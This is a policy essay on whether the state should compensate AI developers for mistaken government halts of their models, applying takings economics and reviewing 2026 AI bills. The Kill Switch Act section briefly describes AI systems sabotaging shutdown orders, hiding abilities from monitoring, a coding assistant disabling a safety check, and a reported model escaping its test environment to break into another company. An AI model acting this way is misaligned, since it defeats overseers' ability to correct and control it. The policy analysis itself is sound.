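Whether the example firm should receive $270 million or nothing after a mistaken halt depends on the purpose of compensation. Lawyers and economists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly with roads and building land in mind. Some want the state to pay in order to reassure people who might lose property next. Others think compensation makes owners careless about risk, and their critics reply that officials also become careless when they can regulate without paying for the losses they cause.

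### What it costs to leave losers unpaid

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, Michelman (1967) argued that the state should pay whenever demoralisation costs exceed settlement costs. Demoralisation costs are what society loses if the state doesn't pay, which includes the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that people give up because they fear the same treatment. Settlement costs are the time and effort needed to work out who should get what. They exclude the compensation itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to the owner. If both costs exceed the measure's net benefit, the state shouldn't act.

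Suppose a halt brings a net benefit of $730 million, and settling the developer's claim would take $20 million of lawyers' and experts' time. If the state refuses to pay, other developers stop showing officials their models before release, which costs society $100 million. The state should pay, because settling costs less than refusing. It shouldn't pay if the parties would spend $150 million arguing about whether the model was dangerous. Settlement costs also include settling the claims of everyone else whom officials can't easily distinguish from the developer, so they grow quickly if thousands of customers can claim too.

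Michelman argued that a loss caused by the government discourages people more than one caused by an earthquake. His reason was that people can insure against random misfortune or get used to it, but a majority that chooses its victims may choose the same ones again. Potential victims then spend their energy defending themselves. He admitted that this was an unproven assumption about psychology.

He also offered a test of fairness, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal to pay is fair if the owner ought to be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases leaves people like him at less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. A developer might accept unpaid halts on those terms because it also benefits when officials quickly stop a competitor's dangerous model, but it has much less reason to accept them if it is always the one halted.

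Under both tests, an owner's claim is stronger if the loss is large, falls on that owner alone and is easy to measure, and if the public benefit is doubtful. A mistaken halt of one company's model meets most of these conditions. Claims are weaker when a pause binds every developer, because the developers share the burden and can lobby together for something in return.

The two tests can give different results when an order is secret. An official who counted only costs and benefits might decide not to pay the owner because nobody else would find out, but Michelman recognised that fairness would still require payment.

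### Why a promise to pay can encourage bad projects

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, reached the uncomfortable conclusion that paying nothing can be efficient. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, restate the argument in a simple model. An owner spends *x* dollars improving land, which is then worth *V(x)*. There is a probability *p* that the government will take the land and demolish whatever is on it. Society gains from another dollar of improvement only while

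(1 − *p*) × *V′(x)* > 1,

where *V′(x)* is the value that the extra dollar adds. If the government pays full market value, the owner receives *V(x)* whether or not it takes the land. He therefore ignores *p* and keeps spending until *V′(x)* = 1, which is too much. To avoid this, the payment must not rise with the owner's spending. A payment of zero is the simplest one that doesn't.

Suppose a developer can spend $5 billion on a model that would be worth $20 billion, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it will prove too dangerous and the government will rightly ban it for good.

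| Payment after the ban | Calculation, in $ billion | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 20 − 5 | −$1 billion |
| Training cost | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 − 5 | +$3 billion |
| Market value | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 20 − 5 | +$15 billion |

Society shouldn't want this project, because it costs $5 billion and a one-in-five chance of something worth $20 billion has an expected value of only $4 billion. Only the no-payment rule deters the developer from starting it.

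If the state refunds training costs, a developer can't lose money on a ban. It would still expect to make $150 million if the chance of a ban were 99 per cent. In the 80 per cent case, any refund above $1.25 billion, a quarter of the cost, gives the project an expected profit. Even so, refunds have some support. Germany paid its power companies for wasted investments, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the Fifth Amendment may require compensation for money spent on a model whose release the government restricts.

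Few developers would start a project with an 80 per cent chance of a ban, and when the chance is lower, the choice of rule may not affect whether they build. If the chance is 20 per cent, the developer expects to make $11 billion even without compensation. The rule still affects how carefully it builds. Halving the chance to 10 per cent adds $2 billion to the expected profit of a developer that bears the loss, but nothing to that of a developer guaranteed full market value.

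The conclusion changes if the owner can influence the government's decision. Miceli and Segerson explain that when officials weigh the owner's loss before they act, an owner who expects too little compensation has a reason to invest more, because officials are less likely to take more valuable property. A developer that expects no compensation might rush its model into hospitals and payment systems so that officials would be reluctant to ban it. In theory, the state can prevent this by promising a fixed sum equal to what the property would be worth if the owner had invested sensibly. For AI, a legislature would have to set that sum before anyone knew what the model could do.

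*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) disputes the whole result, arguing that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest. However, the landowners in its model also decide how much land the government may acquire, and a single AI developer has no such control.

### Leaving the risk with investors

Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) extended the argument from land to every change in government policy. A competitor can make a $20 billion model obsolete overnight, and few people think the state should compensate its owner. Kaplow saw a new law as a similar risk. Investors can price, spread or insure against it, and compensation would protect them from the consequences of their own investment decisions.

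He took private insurance seriously as an alternative, but Masur and Nash (2010) concluded that private markets can't provide enough of it because insurers can't price the risk that the law will change. An insurer would have struggled to price the risk of the June 2026 halt. Ten days earlier, an executive order had stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models, as the Center for American Progress points out. The order didn't rule out the use of other powers, but it gave investors little warning.

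Kaplow's stronger reply is that large companies have many shareholders, who can spread their money across other firms. A pension fund with a small stake in the example firm is barely affected by a $270 million loss. A start-up with one model cannot spread the risk so easily, and a founder or an engineer paid mostly in shares may not be able to either.

In a later article, *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) considered government bans on harmless things. If a ban will make a factory worthless, it is better that the company builds less of it, even if the ban is a mistake, because the investment is wasted either way. Likewise, compensating AI developers for mistaken permanent bans would encourage them to train good models that then sit unused. Kaplow recognised that the fear of a mistaken ban also discourages products that would have benefited people, but compensation helps with this mainly if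 it leads officials to make fewer mistakes. This objection to compensation is weaker for a temporary halt, because the public regains access to the model.

### When a halt costs the agency nothing

Suppose the example firm's newest model might cause $100 billion of harm. An 18-day halt costs the firm $270 million, so it is worthwhile if its chance of averting the harm exceeds 0.27 per cent ($0.27 billion ÷ $100 billion). A permanent ban costs $20 billion, so that chance must exceed 20 per cent.

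These figures are rough. Customers also lose when a model goes offline, and if they lost as much as the firm, the threshold for the halt would double to 0.54 per cent. If the firm's own net loss of $6.7 billion better measures the ban's cost, the threshold for a ban falls to 6.7 per cent. The thresholds apply to the chance that the order prevents the harm, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a halt may prevent nothing if attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model.

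The gap between the two thresholds is a reason to act in stages. A 1 per cent chance easily justifies taking the model offline for 18 days while engineers test it, but it is far too low to justify a ban.

An agency that never pays has no financial reason to observe either threshold. It might order a halt on a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, even though the halt would prevent an average of only $100 million of harm and cost the firm $270 million. Economists call this fiscal illusion, meaning that officials count only the costs that appear in their own budget. Blume and colleagues made an exception for this problem, accepting that some compensation may be needed to correct officials' incentives.

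When officials don't have to pay compensation, they can also choose the wrong method of regulating. Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, compares takings with the military draft. An army that can conscript soldiers cheaply will use them for work that machines would do at less cost to the country. Likewise, an AI agency that pays its own testers but pays nothing for a halt may keep a model offline for weeks to avoid paying for a few days of overtime.

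Critics of AI shutdown powers expect officials to overuse them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that such a power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

But Kaplow pointed out that the fiscal illusion argument covers only the losses an agency doesn't bear. The agency also doesn't receive the $100 billion when it prevents a disaster. If it had to pay for every halt out of its own budget and got no credit for disasters that never happened, it might refuse to act even when the chance of disaster was 5 per cent. Members of Congress had similar worries about the old pesticide indemnities. Large companies are also good at making officials notice their losses, whereas the future victims of a cyberattack don't know they will be victims and can't hire lobbyists.

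There is some evidence that too little intervention has been the more common failure so far. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. This can't settle the argument, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the harmless models that officials might wrongly halt. Perez treats both wrongful stops and failures to stop as design problems.

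### Paying only for bad decisions

*Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 1994) proposes a rule meant to discipline both the government and owners. The government pays full compensation if the owner's loss from a measure exceeds the public's benefit, and nothing otherwise. An agency that wants to avoid paying will then issue only worthwhile orders. Owners who expect no compensation for a justified ban won't over-invest. If everybody responds as the theory predicts, the government never pays.

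In the example firm's case, preventing a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion of harm is worth $1 billion. Under this standard, the government would owe the firm nothing for the $270 million halt but $20 billion for a permanent ban. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, it would owe compensation for the halt as well.

Miceli and Segerson think the rule explains some puzzling American cases. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania had gone too far when it made companies leave coal in the ground to stop the houses above from collapsing. In 1987 it upheld a very similar Pennsylvania law without requiring payment. On their account, the coal was worth more than the houses in 1922, but the houses were worth more by the 1980s. The wartime gold mines fit the rule less well, since the owners received nothing even though closing the mines moved fewer miners to other work than hoped.

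Another reason Kaplow doubted the value of such rules is that a court able to tell that a policy is bad could simply stop it. This objection is weaker for a short halt, because the model may be back online before any court has heard the evidence, leaving money as the only remedy. Kaplow also accepted that the prospect of paying might improve government decisions.

The economist Benjamin Hermalin devised a rule, also discussed by Miceli and Segerson, that makes the owner pay instead. The owner may keep the property if it pays the government what the public would have gained by taking it. At a 0.1 per cent risk, the example firm would pay $100 million to avoid a $270 million loss. At 1 per cent it would have to pay $1 billion, so it would accept the halt. The rule works only if officials state the risk honestly, and a payment to the Treasury does not itself compensate people who lose their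 electricity.

### Five standards for AI

A legislature has five main options. The table shows what the state would pay under each for the 18-day halt. "Reasonable" means reasonable given the evidence officials had, or could have obtained, at the time.

| Standard | The danger was real | Reasonable mistake | Unreasonable mistake | Main point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $270 million | $270 million | $270 million | The size of the loss |
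| Never pay for safety | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the aim was safety |
| Pay for seizures but not halts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Who controlled the asset |
| Pay for unreasonable orders | Nothing | Nothing | $270 million | What officials knew |
| Pay for any mistaken halt | Nothing | $270 million | $270 million | Whether the danger existed |

The over-investment problem counts against only the first of these standards. If the state always pays market value, the developer in the earlier example expects to make $15 billion from a model that the government will probably have to ban. Under the other four standards, it receives nothing for a justified ban and expects to lose $1 billion, so it doesn't start. Kaplow's argument is therefore a good reason not to insure developers against the discovery that their models are dangerous, but a weaker reason for refusing to pay when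 the models aren't dangerous.

A rule that the state never pays when it acts for safety is cheap to administer, but it is broader than the exceptions for danger that American courts recognise. The agency would owe nothing for a halt, however weak its evidence. Paying for seizures but not halts is close to current American law, and a judge can apply it easily because it is usually clear who held the chips. But it gives officials a financial reason to choose a halt when a seizure would be safer. If hackers were about to steal a model's weights, the best response might be to move the file to a government vault. An official who would have to pay for that might instead order the model switched off and leave the file where it was.

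Paying for every mistaken halt gives almost exactly the right incentive to an agency that weighs the harm it prevents against the compensation it pays. Suppose officials suspect 100 models, one of which would cause $100 billion of harm, and halt all of them for 18 days. They would owe $26.7 billion in compensation for the 99 harmless ones. That is much less than the harm prevented, so the halts are still worthwhile. Developers also still have a reason to build safely, because a developer whose model was dangerous gets no compensation.

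Proof is difficult, especially for a model whose training the government stopped halfway, so a law would have to say who bears the burden of proof. Judging officials by the evidence they had at the time is easier if they kept proper records, but it leaves an innocent developer with the full cost of the officials' reasonable mistake. Under Michelman's fairness test, that developer has one of the strongest claims to compensation.

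Which part of government pays matters almost as much as the standard. Officials may hesitate in a real emergency if their own agency has to pay, but they have little reason to be careful if the Treasury pays everything. A legislature could charge the agency a small share, perhaps 5 per cent, which would be $13.5 million here.

Competitors could also contribute to compensation. Kaplow stresses that changes in the law produce winners as well as losers. During a halt, the example firm loses $20 million of the $50 million a day that the model earned, so competitors could gain up to $360 million in sales over 18 days. A levy on all developers would recover some of that.

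### Catastrophic risk

If the possible harm is large enough, a cost-benefit calculation will support almost any order. If a model might cause $10 trillion of harm, an 18-day halt is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is 0.0027 per cent, and a permanent ban when it is 0.2 per cent. No existing test can distinguish a risk of 0.001 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Miceli and Segerson's rule would then hardly ever require payment for a halt, and a court couldn't check the agency's estimate. A reasonableness standard works better here if it examines whether officials ran the tests they had time for, compared other models, and shortened the halt once they knew more.

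Some AI proposals assume that allowing a dangerous model is far worse than stopping a safe one. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a draft bill that would have required permits for the most capable systems. In an emergency, the president could have suspended permits, seized weights or stopped all frontier AI work for up to a year without further approval from Congress. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi (2024) defended these powers because he thought a president facing an imminent AI disaster would act anyway and should have legal authority to do so. He also questioned the bill's appeals process for developers, arguing that several chances to overturn a refusal make it more likely that a dangerous model is approved.

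Compensation can fit that position, because a developer that claims money afterwards doesn't delay the halt, as it would by seeking an injunction. A year's halt of its newest model would cost the example firm about $5.5 billion, and a firm that expects to recover some of this if the model proves harmless has less reason to fight the order on the first day. But Kaplow's case for leaving the loss with investors is strongest for developers that trained their models under such a permit law, because they would have known about the emergency powers.

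The same model bill exempted existing systems from its permit requirement. Kaplow's analysis suggests that compensation is a better way to protect past investment, because exempted producers go on causing harm after compensated ones would have stopped.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes something closer to a seizure. States would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The argument for acting this early is that a dangerous model is much harder to contain once somebody has trained it. Always paying market value could make the plan unaffordable, since the plan would cover most of the world's AI chips. But if the example firm kept title to its $8 billion of chips and could still use them for permitted work, the state could reasonably pay only for moving them and for the time they stood idle. The firm would have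 a much better claim to the full value if the monitors later switched the chips off for good.

### Secret evidence

A developer can't show that officials were unreasonable if it isn't allowed to see the evidence they relied on. A standard of reasonableness therefore needs the rule from the second Kadi judgment, that courts disregard evidence the government won't show even to the judges. Officials could still protect a valuable source by withholding the evidence, but the state would then have to pay for the halt.

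A rule that the state pays for any mistaken halt depends less on secret information, because an independent laboratory can test the model itself. The laboratory would need to know which ability worried the government, but not how the government found out about it. A rule that the state pays for seizures is easier still to apply, since who has the chips is seldom a secret. A rule that the state never pays for safety orders is the most vulnerable to secrecy, because a government could call any order a safety order and refuse to explain it.

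### Politically motivated orders

Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and officials halt only the one whose chief executive has criticised the president. The evidence supports halting any of them, so the order is reasonable, and the danger is real. Under either of the last two standards, the state would therefore pay nothing. Yet this is the kind of deliberate targeting that Michelman feared. Kaplow, despite his doubts about compensation, thought that the abuse of power against a single owner might explain why constitutions protect property.

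A law could presume that compensation is due when officials halt one model, leave comparable models running and can't explain why. Under current American law, proof that the officials had a bad motive might defeat the claim, so the new law should also say that it never does.

Compensation alone probably won't deter such orders, since taxpayers bear the cost and the official gets the political benefit. A court that can lift the order quickly is better protection. Always paying compensation creates the opposite danger of favouritism. A friendly developer whose $20 billion model is about to lose its customers to a better one might welcome a ban if the government paid last week's market price for the model.

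### Developers who hid the danger

If a developer conceals bad test results, the market price of its model is too high, and a state that always pays market value rewards the concealment. A state that pays only when a halt was mistaken avoids this, because the developer gets nothing if the danger was real.

A rule that compensates developers for unreasonable orders could reward a firm for hiding evidence of danger. Suppose the example firm's own tests show that its model can attack power grids, and the firm deletes the results. Officials then halt the model because of a rumour. The order was unreasonable on the evidence they had, so the firm could claim $270 million even though its model was dangerous. The law should therefore judge the order as if officials had also known everything the developer hid from them. If a developer instead withheld results showing that its model was safe, it shouldn't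 recover losses for the days the halt would have been shortened by producing them.

The state should also compensate voluntary halts, on the same terms as those it orders, provided that the developer reports the problem promptly and the agency agrees that the model should stay off while it investigates. If the state paid only for halts it ordered, a developer that discovered a possible danger would lose $15 million a day by switching its model off voluntarily, and might prefer to wait for an order.

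## How existing AI laws and pending bills measure up

Lawmakers drafting AI halt powers in 2026 have written far more about who may order a halt than about who bears the loss if the order was mistaken. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in Congress, has no compensation clause, and neither does the EU's AI Act, the only measure in the table that is already law.

The table describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. The bill's sponsor had not released the full text of her revision by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

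| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted measures | Proportionality clause | Time limit | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Cut off users, shut the model down | Yes | None | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Suspend or limit development, release or internal use | — | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Expedited hearing; district court; D.C. Circuit | — |
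| SAFE AI Act draft | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Halt a model or block its release | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Commerce Department regulator | Refuse approval, block release | — | — | — | — |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release without joining the testing programme | Energy Department | Ban on release, demand for weights, fines | — | — | — | — |
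| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Federal court | Block release or use | — | — | By a judge, before the halt | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Same words, plus general EU law | None | EU General Court | None |
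| Center for AI Policy model law | Emergency | President | Suspend permits, seize weights, stop all frontier work | — | Up to a year | — | — |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut the system down. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

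Four kinds of event count as a covered incident if they happen outside structured testing. The first two are a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down and a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. The third is a system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Only the third has a minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish its task sooner might qualify.

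The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A court could use those words to reject a nationwide shutdown over the coding assistant's shortcut. But they only require the order to be proportionate to the incident, whereas a European judge would also ask whether a milder measure would have worked and how much the owner lost. The bill does list milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, but the secretary has to consider them only when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. Congress could add a sentence requiring the secretary to consider them when ordering a halt too.

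The trigger is also narrower than the sponsors suggest. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the June 2026 halt, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But the trigger requires that a covered incident has already happened, and a way around safeguards that researchers find before criminals do is hard to fit into any of the four categories. Lieu's office also cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Officials would argue that the structured test ended when the model got out, though OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was part of a test.

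A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and its petition does not suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The example firm could lose $105 million in that first week without learning the reason for the order, because the bill requires the secretary to explain it to Congress but not to the developer. Courts would probably require some disclosure anyway, as they did in Ralls and KindHearts. The developer has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. The order has no expiry date, so the halt could last a year if the court takes that long to rule.

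Developers whose models run on somebody else's servers face a less obvious gap. The definition of a covered entity includes a company that only operates a system and offers it to customers. If the secretary sent the order to a cloud company hosting the example firm's model, only the cloud company would have the right to petition, though the firm would bear most of the loss.

The bill better protects the weights by requiring a developer that receives an order to preserve them, along with the system's activity records. The order therefore remains a halt, and the developer can resume if officials were wrong. An independent laboratory could also test the same weights later to find out whether the danger was real.

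### The Commerce Department bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency power can reach models in development and inside the company, as well as those on sale. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so officials would not have to wait for an incident.

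In return, the developer gets better procedure, including the right to ask for an expedited hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). According to a PolicyRisk summary, provisional orders lapse after about 45 days, and final orders last up to 90 days and are renewable. A full-length provisional order would cost the example firm $675 million, and a 90-day final order after it would bring the total to more than $2 billion. Together, the two orders would use up about 30 per cent of the 444 days of income that make up the model's value.

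The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should stop the Commerce Department from using export law to avoid the hearing. If an official still described the same danger as an ordinary export problem, a judge would have to look past that description, as the House of Lords did in the De Keyser's Royal Hotel case.

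Trahan has been rewriting the bill, so far without Obernolte's agreement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that it would still let the government block dangerous models. They consider another bill, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three now before Congress.

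The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors promise emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also promise due process, but their announcement doesn't mention compensation.

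The bill's timetable could make mistakes more likely at first. Hashim and colleagues point out that the secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, officials could switch off a model without the full testing system meant to determine whether it is dangerous.

The draft would also let the department's AI testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. A developer would find it very hard to get compensation for such a limit, because it would keep earning money from its existing models and lose only the profits it expected from a better one.

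Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement might affect compensation more than any emergency clause, because a developer that trained a model under the Act would know that it still needed a licence. The same knowledge weakened Allied-General's claim over the Barnwell plant. But the owners of models already on sale invested when no such licence existed, so the bill's treatment of those models deserves close attention.

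### Tests before release, and a judge before the halt

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of the testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations could not release them without taking part in the testing, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The senators introduced the bill in 2025 and were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

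As in Monsanto, the pesticide case, handing over weights raises the question of what the government has promised to do with a company's secrets. A developer would want the law to let the department use the weights only for testing and to require it to delete its copy afterwards.

The penalties differ enough to affect whether a developer would obey a shutdown order. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, they start at $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity. The example firm loses $15 million a day when its newest model is off, so paying the minimum would be much cheaper than obeying. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day might not deter a single violation either, but an executive who deliberately disobeyed an emergency order could go to prison. The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day, which is more than the firm would lose by obeying.

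Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would favor the developer when officials miss a deadline, whereas the Kill Switch Act would leave the developer to bear the losses from the delay. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The public would then bear the risk of a model whose review was unfinished.

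Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there is a foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds in the table. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

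Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of income to a halt, so it has an obvious interest in making halts harder to order. But asking a judge first has respectable support, since Judge Carr required it for the freeze on KindHearts. It can also be quick, because under the ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough.

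Those rules also contain a model for compensation. A private company that asks for such an order must normally put up security to compensate the other side if it was wrongly restrained. The federal government is exempt. Congress could keep that exemption but require the government to compensate a developer that was wrongly restrained.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

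Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which costs the provider far more. A provider could argue that proportionality, which binds the Commission in any case, requires at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

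The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The Act also borrows procedural rights from the EU's product safety rules, under which officials must state their exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case, they can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. These protections are better than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the financial result may be the same, because a provider receives no compensation when officials take care but still make a mistake.

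Of the proposals in the table, only the Center for AI Policy's model law expressly gives officials an emergency power to seize weights. If officials had stopped all frontier work for a year under that law, developers seeking compensation would have had to overcome the gold mine decision, but a developer whose weights officials had seized and used would have had a strong takings claim.

### Too much power or too little

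President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September, writing that strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects more specifically that officials would misuse a shutdown power. The Kill Switch Act lends his objection some support because it defines loss of control loosely and sets no expiry date. The objection has less force against the FRONTIER Act, which requires officials to prove their case and keep renewing the order.

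Other critics think the proposals give officials too little power. The journalist Shakeel Hashim says Anthropic's draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Under current law, the Commerce Department can at least send a letter and see the model go offline that evening. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, supports the Kill Switch Act but wants more done about the risk of human extinction.

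Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. They plan to permanently ban "superintelligence", which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", WLRN reports. Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline on 30 November, which included government authority to block unsafe models. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Developers would dispute whether the definition of superintelligence covers models already on sale, and the answer could be worth $20 billion to the example firm.

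Both groups of critics are partly right about the Kill Switch Act. It defines an incident too broadly, yet it gives officials no clear power to act when testing reveals a danger before anything goes wrong.

Its sponsors can fix this if they reintroduce the bill after Congress's term ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

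### What a compensation clause would have to settle

Congress could amend one of these bills to require the government to pay for any mistaken halt, which is one of the five standards a legislature could adopt. It would still have to specify how much the example firm would receive for its 18-day halt, where the firm would file its claim and what could defeat the claim.

The safest starting point for calculating compensation is the firm's net loss of $270 million, plus the cost of obeying the order, such as storing the weights and notifying customers. An order that stops training needs its own rule, because an unfinished model has no sales yet. If the firm has saved the half-trained weights, it can resume later, and its main direct cost is rent for idle chips. But if competitors will make the model obsolete on the same date regardless of the delay, a 90-day delay before release can cost the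 firm as much as a 90-day halt after release.

Congress could also leave the first few days of a halt uncompensated. If it excluded seven days, the government would pay for 11 of the 18 days, or $165 million. Officials could investigate an alarming report during that first week without owing compensation, and would have a reason to finish quickly. The clause would have to count repeated halts of the same model together, or an agency could avoid paying by ordering a series of week-long halts.

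The compensation clause should name as claimants both the model's owner and the company that receives the order, since the two may differ. Covering customers is harder, because examining thousands of small claims could cost more than the sums at stake. A workable limit would be to cover only the fees customers had prepaid for the days without service. The developer could refund those fees and add the refunds to its own claim, unless its claim for lost sales already includes them. Shareholders shouldn't receive a second payment for a loss the company has already recovered.

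The clause would apply only to federal orders unless Congress extended it. None of the three new Commerce Department bills overrides stronger state laws, so California might halt a developer instead, and the developer would then have to rely on the Constitution or state law for compensation.

An appeals court such as the D.C. Circuit normally works from the agency's written record and hears no witnesses. It can decide whether an order was lawful, but it is poorly equipped to decide whether a model was dangerous. A panel that includes engineers and accountants could decide that by examining the preserved weights, with appeals going to the Court of Federal Claims. A compensation clause should let a developer challenge the order and claim money at the same time, which the present rules generally prevent. It also shouldn't require the developer to win the challenge before being paid, because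 a court may dismiss the challenge as moot once the halt has ended.

A developer has six years to bring an ordinary claim against the federal government, which is far too long for a technology that changes this quickly. The law could instead require the developer to give notice within 30 days of the halt's end and submit its accounts within six months, by which time it should know which customers have returned. The government also needs a deadline. It might have to pay half of the undisputed loss within 90 days of an initial finding that the halt was mistaken, and the rest with interest after the final decision. If the panel later found that the danger was real, the developer would repay the money.

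A firm that conceals dangerous test results should lose its whole claim to compensation. For lesser faults, it is fairer to deduct only the loss they caused. If the firm had a working filter on day six but didn't install it until day ten, it should lose four days' compensation, or $60 million. A paperwork error shouldn't reduce its compensation. The Kill Switch Act already forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, and a compensation clause could do the same.

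The clause should also bar officials from making a developer waive its claim in return for lifting the halt, since the agency that made the mistake would be setting the terms.
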